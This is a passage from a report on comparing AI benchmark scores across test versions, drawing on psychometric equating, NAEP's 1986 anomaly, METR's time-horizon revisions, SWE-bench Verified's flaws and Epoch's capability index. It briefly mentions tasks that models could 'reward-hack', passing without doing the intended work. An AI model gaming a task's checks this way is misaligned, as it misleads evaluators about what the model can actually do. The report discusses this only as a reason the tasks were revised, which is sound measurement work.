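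### Lord's argument that equating is impossible or unnecessary

The psychometrician Frederic Lord's strict 1980 definition of equity requires that, at every level of true ability, converted scores from one test have exactly the same distribution as scores on the other. Lord showed that two tests with any measurement error can meet this requirement only if they are already indistinguishable, in which case no conversion is needed. Brennan (2010) recounts in *First-order and Second-order Equity in Equating* that people sometimes summarize this result by saying equating is either impossible or unnecessary.

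The easy and hard tests from the start of this report show the difficulty. Suppose each has 100 questions. The strongest of the three models, with θ = 3, should score about 98 on the easy test and 50 on the hard one, and chance typically moves those scores by 1.3 and 5 points. A conversion from hard-test scores to easy-test scores that gets the averages right has to compress high scores on the hard test into a narrow range at the top of the easy one. This shrinks the 5 points to about 0.35, compared with 1.3 on the easy test, so the model's result is much steadier if it takes the hard test. For the weakest model, with θ = 1, the two tests are equally noisy even after conversion. Stretching the conversion to correct the spread for the strongest model would give the wrong averages for models of slightly different ability.

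Two weaker requirements are more practical. "First-order equity" requires only that a test-taker can expect the same average score from either test after conversion. "Second-order equity" also requires the same variance. Brennan works out when these hold, using the classical model in which each score is a true score plus random error, and assuming that the true scores on the two tests match perfectly. If the conversion is linear, equal reliability guarantees first-order equity, and also second-order equity if the size of the error doesn't depend on ability. If the conversion is curved, both usually hold only approximately, and high reliability generally improves the approximation.

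Brennan's formulas suggest that equating requires the two tests to be equally reliable, although Lord's own list of requirements did not include this and *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement* calls it more of a convenience than a requirement. Suppose that in the worked example above, the old test has a reliability of 0.81 and the new one 0.64. The SD of true scores is the SD of observed scores times the square root of the reliability, which gives 9 on the old test and 9.6 on the new. A model with a true score of 72 on the new test is 24/9.6 = 2.5 true-score SDs above the mean, so its true score on the old test is 60 + 2.5 × 9 = 82.5. Linear equating gives it 80 on average. The model therefore loses 2.5 points by taking the new test, and a model equally far below the mean gains 2.5. The converted scores also have nearly twice the error variance of scores on the old test.

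### Deciding who takes which test

If old models average 60 on the old test and new models average 48 on the new one, the new test may be harder or the new models may be worse. To tell which, an evaluator needs data that separate the tests' difficulty from the models' ability. There are three main designs for collecting such data.

In the single-group design, everybody takes both tests. Students get tired, and they may learn answers to the second test from the first. Models start each test afresh, which makes this the natural design for AI. It is also the only one of the three that directly shows how strongly scores on the two tests correlate. However, the design is harder to use when developers withdraw old models. Very weak models may also score near zero on the new test and very strong ones near 100% on the old, so only the models in between provide much information about how to convert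 scores.

The equivalent-groups design divides test-takers at random and gives each half a different test. Exam boards can do this with thousands of students by handing out the two papers alternately. The design suits AI badly because the groups of models would be small. If scores have an SD of 10, the means of two random groups of ten models will typically differ by about 4.5 points by chance, and the conversion would treat that as a difference in difficulty.

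In the common-item design, different groups take the two tests, but both groups also answer a shared set of questions, called the anchor. Suppose old models average 60 on the old test and 50 on the anchor, while new models average 66 on the new test and 65 on the anchor. One simple method, chained linear equating, converts new scores to the anchor's scale using the new models' results, then converts anchor scores to the old test's scale using the old models' results. The new models' average of 66 corresponds to 65 on the anchor, which is 15 points above the old models' anchor average. If the old test and the anchor have the same SD, that corresponds to 60 + 15 = 75 on the old test. The estimated gain is therefore 15 points, while comparing the raw averages on the two tests would give a gain of only 6.

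This result depends on the anchor. The method assumes that each conversion, estimated from one group's data, also holds for the other group, and it works best if the anchor is a miniature version of both tests. Reused questions are also the most likely to have leaked into training data. If 5 of the new models' 65 anchor points come from having seen the questions, the correct result is 70, and a third of the apparent gain is an artefact.

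Errors also build up when an evaluator links a third test to the second and a fourth to the third. If each link has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, a chain of three links has a standard error of about 3.5 points. From 1994 to 2016, the SAT's developers limited this problem by linking each new version to four old ones.

### Why regression is not equating

Evaluators who have scores for the same models on two tests often fit a regression line to them. This is a reasonable way to predict one score from the other, but it isn't equating. The regression formula multiplies the slope by the correlation between the tests, r:

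predicted old score = 60 + r × (10/12) × (new score − 48)

With r = 0.8, regression predicts an old score of 76 from a new score of 72, where linear equating gave 80. The reverse regression converts that 76 to a new score of only 63.4, almost 9 points below the original 72. Linear equating, by contrast, converts 72 to 80 and 80 back to 72.

Regression pulls every prediction towards the mean, because an extreme score on one test is usually due partly to luck or to skills that the other test doesn't measure. That makes 76 the best guess at what the model would score on the old test. But a trend line built from such guesses would be biased, because they have an SD of 8 instead of 10 and are lowered most for the newest models, which tend to be the furthest above the mean. If evaluators plotted predicted scores for new models beside actual scores for old ones, progress would appear to slow when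 the test changed.

The choice matters less as the correlation rises, and at r = 1 the two formulas are identical. Moses cites a rule of thumb from Dorans that people should align the scales of two different tests only if the scores correlate at 0.866 or more. At that correlation, predicting a test-taker's score on one test from their score on the other gives half the typical error of guessing the mean every time. The proportional reduction in error is 1 − √(1 − r²), so a correlation of 0.8 reduces it by only 40%.

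### What each kind of link supports

Most pairs of AI benchmarks are too different for equating, but weaker links can still support weaker claims. The terms vary between authors. "Calibration" is especially ambiguous because it can also mean fitting an IRT model, so Moses avoids it. The table uses it in the National Research Council's sense.

| Kind of link | Suitable tests | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
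| Equating | Two versions built to the same specification and run in the same way | Either score can replace the other for any purpose, including a pass mark |
| Calibration | Tests of the same subject that differ in length, difficulty or reliability | The scores are on one scale, though one may be much less precise |
| Concordance | Tests with similar uses but different content | The two scores have the same standing within the group studied |
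| Prediction | Any two correlated tests taken by the same group | A model with this score on one test will probably score about this much on the other, within a stated margin |

Calibration can put scores from a 100-question extract of a 1,000-question benchmark on the full benchmark's scale. The extract's scores keep their larger margin of error, though, and someone who sees only the converted number may forget that. Indexes that combine many benchmarks on a common scale rely on calibration with IRT models.

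The published tables that match SAT scores to ACT scores are concordances. A similar table for two coding benchmarks could show that 70% on one and 45% on the other give a model the same rank among the models tested. It would not show that a particular model that scores 70% on the first would score 45% on the second, or that the table would be accurate for next year's models.

In 1997 Virginia replaced one commercial school test with another and established a weaker link between them by giving both to a sample of students. The eighth-grade maths scores of 596 students correlated at 0.81. According to the National Research Council, performance predicted from the old test closely matched actual results for the state as a whole, but varied substantially for individual school districts. A link between AI benchmarks might likewise predict the average score of many models well but a single developer's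 scores poorly.

Links can also go out of date. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the states' own tests than on the national assessment, probably because schools increasingly taught what the state tests covered. That made the state tests easier for each new year of students, while the national one stayed about as hard. A first-year conversion from state to national scores would therefore overstate later students' national performance. A link between two AI benchmarks would become inaccurate in the same way if developers began to train for only one of them.

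The Anchor Test Study of the 1970s shows how expensive a good link between tests can be. It spent $1 million to connect eight commercial reading tests, using about 200,000 students to set national norms and 21 further groups of about 5,000 each to link the tests. The study was already obsolete when its results came out because publishers had changed their tests.

### The apparent fall in American reading scores in 1986

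Scores can stop being comparable even if the questions stay the same. The best-known case comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has tested samples of American schoolchildren since 1969. In its 1986 results, the reading scores of 9- and 17-year-olds were much lower than in 1984.

NAEP's own staff didn't believe the drop in reading scores, and Rothman (1988) reported their reasons at the time in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*. The scores of 13-year-olds looked normal, as did the results in other subjects, and publishers of other reading tests had seen no similar decline. NAEP delayed its report and looked for a cause. The staff considered the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which had happened on a day of testing and might have upset the children.

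Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control. The remaining possible explanation was the many small changes that NAEP had made to the assessment itself. The researchers could not estimate the effect of these changes from the existing data, because the children had changed along with the test and nobody had taken both versions under comparable conditions.

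*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) describes a separate review by an expert panel, which found that the 1986 test had taken place 22 days earlier in the year and had asked pupils more background questions. The gap between strong and weak readers had also widened, which suggested that the changes had mainly hurt the weak ones. The panel also thought that the 1984 scores might have been unusually high, since new graduation requirements could have led more weak students to drop out before the test. One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, dissented, arguing that the decline was real and that the move away from phonics teaching might have contributed to it.

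To settle the question, NAEP ran a bridge study in 1988, giving both the 1984 and the 1986 versions to students in the same year, so that a change in the nation's reading ability could not explain lower scores on one version. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) analysed the results. According to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), the analysis concluded that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its earlier level by 1988. Most of the apparent fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Zwick (1992) specifies that the order of the questions had changed too. According to the National Research Council, no single change was large enough to explain the fall, but many very small effects added up.

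The 1990 report's advice was, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." NAEP was already doing this, having split its testing in two after the 1986 assessment. Kolen explains in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* that the main assessment could change with school curricula, while a separate long-term assessment kept the same booklets and procedures. When NAEP had to update the long-term assessment in 2004, it ran the old and new procedures side by side. Haertel (2016) notes in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* that the results differed by only a few points, and NAEP could continue the trend on the same scale.

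But what a test measures can change even when its questions stay the same. Kolen gives the example of a science question about acid rain that NAEP used four times between 1978 and 1988. It became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because children had learned more science.

### How many models a link needs

A bridge study of AI benchmarks can use only the models with scores on both tests, and there are often very few. Costa examined two such bridges, with seven and six models, by regressing new scores on old ones.

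Seven models had time horizons under both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of METR's test. The simplest link between the versions would multiply every horizon by the same number, which gives a line with a slope of 1 on a logarithmic scale. Costa estimated a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out any one model gave a slope between 1.126 and 1.275. With a slope of 1.206, a horizon 8 times as long as another model's under the old version becomes about 12 times as long under the new one. The change of version therefore altered the apparent rate of progress as well as the level, and no single correction factor will convert old estimates into new ones.

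For MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the slope depended on how Costa expressed the scores:

| Scale | Estimated slope |
|---|---|
| Logit (the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer) | 0.976 |
| Probit (a similar scale based on the normal curve) | 1.043 |
| Percentage points | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.984 |

Whether progress was faster on the hard test above than on the easy one depends on the scale. From the first model to the second, the expected score rose by 15 percentage points on the hard test and 7 on the easy one, but the odds of success rose by the same factor on both, so the gains in logits were equal. Logits have the advantage of respecting the limits at 0% and 100%, but Costa notes that this alone doesn't make them the correct choice.

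The logit slope of 0.976 is close to 1, but with only six models its confidence interval runs from 0.793 to 1.159. Costa calculates that each bridge had an 80% chance of detecting a departure from 1 only if the departure was about 25% or more. He estimates that detecting a 10% departure with the same probability would take about 23 models for the MMLU pair, using logits, and 31 for the METR pair. A 10% departure matters over long trends. If the true slope between two versions of a time-horizon test is 1.1, growth by a factor of 32 on the old version corresponds to a factor of 45 on the new one.

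These sample sizes assume that the extra models would vary as much in ability, and have scores as noisy, as those already tested. An evaluator who deliberately chose very weak and very strong models could use fewer. Costa's regressions also treat the old scores as free of error, although METR's intervals for single models are wide. Random error in the old scores usually flattens a regression line, so the true METR slope could be steeper than 1.206. But if the two versions share tasks, they probably share some errors too, which can bias the slope in either direction. Costa recommends a model that allows for error in both the old and new scores, and calls the MMLU comparison a stress test, not an equating study. More models would narrow that comparison's interval, but MMLU and MMLU-Pro would still test somewhat different things.

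## Comparing scores from different versions of a test

Evaluators usually revise a test because they find errors in the answer key, or because the best models score so close to full marks that the test no longer separates them. The revised test is better, but its scores may not be comparable with the old ones. Costa's regression suggested that the newer version of METR's time-horizon test widens the gaps between models' scores. METR published results from both versions for the same models, so the cause of the widening can be traced.

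### What METR changed in January 2026

Version 1.0 of the test had 170 tasks and version 1.1 has 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Of the updated tasks, 27 got a new description, 13 got a new estimate of how long they take a person, and 13 got both. That leaves 102 tasks unchanged, less than half of the new set. Most of the tasks that METR removed or rewrote had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or were easy to "reward-hack", meaning a model could pass without doing the intended work.

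At the same time, METR switched the software that runs the models from Vivaria, which it built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Both the items and the protocol therefore changed.

Version 1.1 mainly improved measurement at the difficult end of the test. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and the margins of error for strong models narrowed. The upper limit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate under version 1.0 to 2.3 times under version 1.1. But METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

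METR re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had them under version 1.0. Some models were no longer available, and others had been too far behind the best models of their day to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed a substantially different scaffold. The new series is not quite uniform, because METR ran an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks with the old software before OpenAI withdrew them.

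These are the seven models for which METR's announcement lists both estimates, in minutes, with their 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change | Interval, version 1.0 | Interval, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | 2.5–10.3 | 1.6–6.9 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | 4.0–16.1 | 1.6–7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | 28–94 | 32–106 |
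| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | 44–144 | 58–170 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | 48–165 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | 68–281 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | 110–1,268 | 170–729 |

The revision lowered the estimates for the two oldest models and raised them for all the newer ones. This pattern is a problem even though the changes look harmless for any single model, since all the new estimates except the one for GPT-4 1106 fall inside the old intervals.

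The time horizon grew between GPT-4 1106, which OpenAI released in November 2023, and Opus 4.5, released two years later, by a factor of 34 on the old version (289/8.5) and 89 on the new one (320/3.6). The second figure is 2.6 times the first, mostly because the new version gives the weaker model, GPT-4 1106, a lower estimate. That lower estimate contributes a factor of 2.4, and the higher estimate for Opus 4.5 contributes a factor of 1.1.

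The estimated doubling time also changed between the two versions. For models released since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the estimated growth from about 4.6 times a year to 6.9. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. The versions cover overlapping but not identical sets of models, so part of the difference may come from which models METR included.

Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time is 196 days on both versions. The figures agree partly because METR never ran the three earliest models on the new tasks and used their old estimates in both calculations. With those points fixed, lower estimates for GPT-4 and higher ones for recent models make the trend more curved but barely change its overall slope. Consistent with this, METR found that a straight line fitted the combined series slightly less well.

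### How much came from the tasks and how much from the software

METR ran three models on all four combinations of old and new tasks with old and new software. The estimated time horizons, in minutes, were:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

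Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon barely changed. Switching the software to Inspect shortened o3's horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks but lengthened it by 3 minutes on the new ones. GPT-4o's horizon fell by about 4 minutes overall. The software accounts for 3.2 of those minutes if we assume it changed before the tasks, but only 1 if we assume the tasks changed first, so there is no unique answer to how much of the fall came from the software.

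Chance also affects the figures, because each comes from a separate set of runs. METR compared results task by task and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, while three other models showed no significant difference. It concluded that the software explains a relatively small share of the changes, and that most of them come from the new tasks and random variation. That seems right for the recent models but is less certain for the older ones, because GPT-4o lost a third of its horizon on the old tasks when only the software changed, and METR's comparison did not include GPT-4 1106, which affects the 34-fold and 89-fold figures most.

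METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend, which means that the quantity being estimated changed. If the short tasks METR added were harder for AI than their length suggests, and the long ones easier, weak models' scores would fall and strong models' scores would rise, as they did.

METR also points out that the new doubling time of 131 days lies inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but acknowledges that this is less reassuring than it sounds. The interval allows for drawing an entirely new set of tasks, whereas version 1.1 keeps 155 of the original 170 in some form, so the two versions should agree more closely than two unrelated tests would.

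A reanalysis of the 228 tasks gives another reason not to read too much into GPT-4's large drop. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used a model that does not assume that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that it does so over most of the range but is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. An AI that can do three-minute tasks therefore needs only a little more ability to do half-hour ones, but much more to go from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour ones, which is also a tenfold increase.

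Both estimates for GPT-4 1106, 8.5 and 3.6 minutes, are in the flat region, where a small change in success rate can move the horizon a long way. The gap between 34-fold and 89-fold growth therefore probably reflects a much smaller difference in estimated ability than it appears to. Part of the growth on either version also comes from crossing a range where tasks get longer without getting much harder. Nguyen and Fithian object to treating every multiple of the horizon as an equal step in capability, though they don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

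### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026, five weeks after the new version came out, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, which changed its results again. It did not change any tasks or rerun any models.

To estimate a time horizon, METR fits this curve to a model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The formula is the IRT curve from the start of this report, with the logarithm of human time in place of item difficulty. METR should have chosen the h and β that best fit the data, but its code also subtracted a penalty proportional to β² from the measure of fit. This technique, called regularisation, discourages extreme estimates, and here it made every curve a little too flat.

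For example, suppose a strong model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1, so the formula gives a time horizon of h = 2 × 4^(1/β) hours. This is 8 hours with β = 1 and 11.3 hours with β = 0.8, which gives a slightly flatter curve through the same point. For a weak model, the flatter curve shortens the horizon instead. If the model succeeds on 20% of 16-minute tasks, its horizon is 4 minutes with β = 1 and 2.8 minutes with β = 0.8.

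The mistake therefore tended to lengthen the horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones, which exaggerated growth. METR found that correcting it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. The estimates in the tables above predate the correction. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by 20% and GPT-4's did not change, the 89-fold growth would become 71-fold.

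A correction like this is much easier to apply to a whole series of scores than a change of tasks. METR had kept the results of every run, so it could refit the curves for all its models, including ones that nobody can run any more. But readers could be misled if they compare a figure they copied in February with one from April.

### Why estimates near the top depend on the curve

The correction affected recent models most because few tasks in the test were still hard for them. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described even the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models succeed on most of it. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. A model with a half-day horizon therefore has few failures on long tasks, so the estimate of where its success rate drops to 50% depends more on the assumed shape of the curve.

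For example, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. The confidence interval's lower limit is about the same as Opus 4.5's estimate from ten weeks earlier, and the upper limit is more than twice the length of any task in the test.

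METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizon as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so when a model fails a few of them, the best-fitting curve is flatter and crosses 50% success at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve could be steeper. Failing a trivial task can therefore add hours to a model's estimated time horizon.

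Other reasonable choices make as much difference. METR fitted a range of alternative curves, which lowered the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35%. The alternative that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit uses a single slope for all models and puts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at a little over 8 hours. But the same alternatives could double the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model should succeed four times out of five.

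The choice of tasks can also change the estimate by hours. About 15% of the tasks are public, and most models do about equally well with or without them. But when METR left them out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Much of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 always completed and Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR thinks Opus 4.6 is probably just good at this sort of optimisation work.

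The human times used to measure task length are also imprecise. METR calculates that 80% of timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest probably include many whose length METR has overestimated, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this could lower the strongest models' time horizons by around 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

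The growth rate of time horizons is less uncertain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the human times, accounting for failed attempts and for how few people had tried some tasks. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the growth rate. However, METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make hard tasks look shorter than they are. This error would affect the growth rate, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for it.

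The move from version 1.0 to 1.1 shortened the post-2023 doubling time by 21%. Changing the tasks affected the trend more than any of the different ways ErnestScribbler analysed the same tasks, which fits METR's judgment that the task distribution is the largest source of uncertainty.

METR's public results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with version 1.1. The warning appeared when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Two estimates of, say, 20 and 30 hours from that version are therefore not evidence that one model is better.

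### The November 2026 update

METR published a further revision in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks. METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at judgment than at coding. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful.

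Adding longer tasks of the same kind extends the scale upwards and helps the test distinguish between the strongest models, but adding open-ended tasks means the test also measures a different trait, judgment. If one score covered both coding and judgment, a model that was much better at coding would score lower than on a coding-only test, and a break in the trend at November 2026 would not mean that progress had slowed.

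The coverage also mixes up versions. Newsroom America writes that the original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, but METR's original estimate, from March 2025, was about seven months. Four months is close to the 131 days that METR later calculated for models since 2023 on version 1.1.

### Anthropic's re-run of an old model

The test can also change while its task stays the same. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, a model has to speed up code that trains a small language model. The score is the speedup, so 10× means the new code takes a tenth of the time.

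A speedup depends on the computer as well as the code. Suppose the original program uses one processor core and the improved one uses every available core. On a machine with twice as many cores, the improved program may run nearly twice as fast while the original takes just as long, so the same code gets a much higher score.

In June 2026 Anthropic re-ran the task on fixed hardware, and Claude Mythos 5 scored a 69.61× speedup. That is 64% higher than the 42.42× published for its predecessor, Mythos Preview. But when Anthropic re-ran Mythos Preview under the new conditions, it scored 60.81×, which reduced the gain to 14%. Mythos Preview's score rose 43% without any change to the model, so most of the apparent progress between the two models came from the change in test setup.

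The system card Anthropic released with Mythos Preview in April gives the model's score as 51.91×, not 42.42×. Measured against 51.91×, Mythos 5's gain would be 34%. Whatever the reason for the discrepancy, it does not affect the 14% comparison, because both scores in that comparison come from the re-run.

Even the 14% figure may be too precise. If repeated attempts by one model vary by about 10%, a gain of this size could be partly luck. The percentage gain in speedup also doesn't measure the percentage gain in ability, because the last possible speedups in a program are usually much harder to find than the first.

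### Benchmarks with faulty questions

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 the technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

Unless the revision replaced hard problems with far easier ones, nearly all of that rise is improvement in how well AI systems solve these problems. Suppose the original answer key was wrong for a tenth of the problems, so correct solutions to them were marked wrong. A model able to solve 5% of the problems would have scored 4.5%, and a model able to solve 97.6% would have scored about 88%. Correcting the key would add half a point to the first score and ten points to the second. If the launch score came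 from the original key and the latest score from the corrected one, the errors would have lowered only the launch score, by about half a point, and the rise is more than 90 points.

By the same arithmetic, a model that scored 88% before the correction and another that scored 97% after it could be equally good. Faulty questions matter little while models fail most of the test, but they become important once models are good enough that the faults account for most of the remaining failures.

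SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems from earlier in this report, began as a correction of this kind. The original SWE-bench had more than 2,000 problems, and some had vague descriptions or tests that rejected valid solutions. In 2024 OpenAI paid software developers to review a sample and kept 500 that passed. The revision doubled GPT-4o's best score, from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified, without any change to the model. If a later model scored 50% on Verified, comparing that score with GPT-4o's original 16% would show a gain of 34 points, but the gain on Verified would be about 17.

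The corrected version also had faults. In early 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model often failed them, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of those, or about 82 problems (16% of the benchmark). OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, and it stopped using the benchmark to measure such models' progress.

These two faults push scores in opposite directions, and by different amounts for different models. If no ordinary solution could pass the 82 flawed problems, ordinary solutions could score at most about 84%. A model could exceed that only if its solutions happened to match details missing from the problem descriptions, which is easier for a model that has seen the real fixes in its training data. Near the top of the benchmark, a higher score might therefore reflect better memory instead of better programming.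 When the audit came out, there was no simple correction for past scores, because removing the flawed problems would deal with the first fault but not the second.

### Fixing the test or preserving the series

After the 1986 reading scores, NAEP's researchers concluded that a test used to measure change should not itself be changed. Taken literally, that rule would have required METR to keep its confusing tasks and OpenAI to keep software tests that reject good solutions. Keeping such faults often distorts comparisons between years, even though the usual defence of the rule is that constant faults cancel out. In the FrontierMath arithmetic, a wrong answer key that lowers a weak model's score by half a point lowers a strong model's by ten, so an unchanged faulty test can make progress appear to slow down just as models reach the top of the scale.

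An error in the answer key, a broken scoring function and METR's misplaced penalty are mistakes, and there is little reason to preserve them. Evaluators can often correct them in old results as well as new ones, by rescoring saved answers or refitting saved data, so the scores remain comparable. Adding 73 tasks, however, is a choice about what to measure, and recalculating old results can't show how GPT-3 would have done on tasks it never attempted.

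METR was right to add the long tasks. In version 1.0, the estimate for Opus 4.5 had an upper limit of 21 hours, more than four times the estimate itself, and later models would have been even harder to place. The drawback is that the new version measures something slightly different for past models. Version 1.1 is clearly better for estimating the level of a recent model. Its figure of 131 days is probably also the better single estimate of the rate of progress since 2023, but the 34-day difference from the old figure shows how much the estimate depends on the tasks.

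As another check, anyone could use METR's published data for both versions to estimate time horizons from the 102 unchanged tasks alone and see whether recent models still gain and old ones still lose. If the pattern disappeared, the new and rewritten tasks would be the likely cause. If it remained, more of it would have to be due to the software or chance. The check would be weakest for the newest models, which already succeed on most of the old tasks. The earliest models would have to be re-run under the new setup, where that is still possible.

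## Indexes that combine many benchmarks on one scale

Leading models approach full marks on most benchmarks within a few years, so no single test can be used to track AI progress for long. Epoch AI tries to solve this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one number for general capability, even if the models were never tested on the same benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index uses scores from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind.

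### How overlapping results create one scale

The method treats a whole benchmark as item response theory (IRT) treats a single question, except that a model gets a percentage on it instead of a pass or a fail:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

The model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D and slope α correspond to the earlier θ, b and a, so a model should score 50% when C equals D. The slope depends on how varied the benchmark's tasks are. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles). A model has to gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope.

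The Rosetta Stone paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have had 6,802 scores, so about four fifths of the table was empty. Models tested on several of the same benchmarks link the scores in such a table, and the paper excluded any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

A tiny example with three models and two benchmarks shows how this works.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Average of known scores |
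|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | not tested | 73% |
| B | 88% | 27% | 57.5% |
| C | not tested | 50% | 50% |

1. Set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0, and assume for now that both slopes are 1.
2. A score of 73% means a capability 1 unit above the difficulty, so A's capability is 1. A score of 88% means 2 units above, so B's is 2.
3. B's 27% on the hard benchmark means that B is 1 unit below its difficulty, which must therefore be 3.
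4. C scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is also 3.

The simple averages rank the three models in exactly the wrong order because C took only the hard benchmark and A took only the easy one. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) finds that averaging gives badly misleading rankings when results are sparse and benchmarks differ a lot in difficulty. The fitted model also predicts the missing scores, about 12% for A on the hard benchmark and about 95% for C on the easy one.

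We can compare C with A only through B. Suppose B had a better scaffold on the hard benchmark and scored 35% instead of 27%. The benchmark's estimated difficulty and C's estimated capability would both drop to 2.6, even though C had not changed. This can happen because many of the scores in the Rosetta Stone data came from outside sources that did not use the same scaffold for every model.

C's lead over B also depends on the assumed slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2 instead of 1, its difficulty would be 2.5 and C's lead would be half as large. The four scores can't show which slope is right. That would require running A on the hard benchmark, where it should score 12% if the slope is 1 and 5% if it is 2. On a 100-question test, the estimate of C's lead would therefore depend on a difference of seven correct answers.

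With real data, a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. The current ECI uses a Bayesian version of the model, which produces a range of plausible values for each quantity and allows for some benchmarks being noisier than others.

### The choice of zero and unit

The predicted scores in the example stay the same if we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. The data therefore can't determine where zero is or how big a unit is, so the index's designers have to choose both.

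The Rosetta Stone paper gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For its public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its rough plan, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, is to keep those two values as it adds benchmarks. If A and C in the example were the two anchors, B would get 140.

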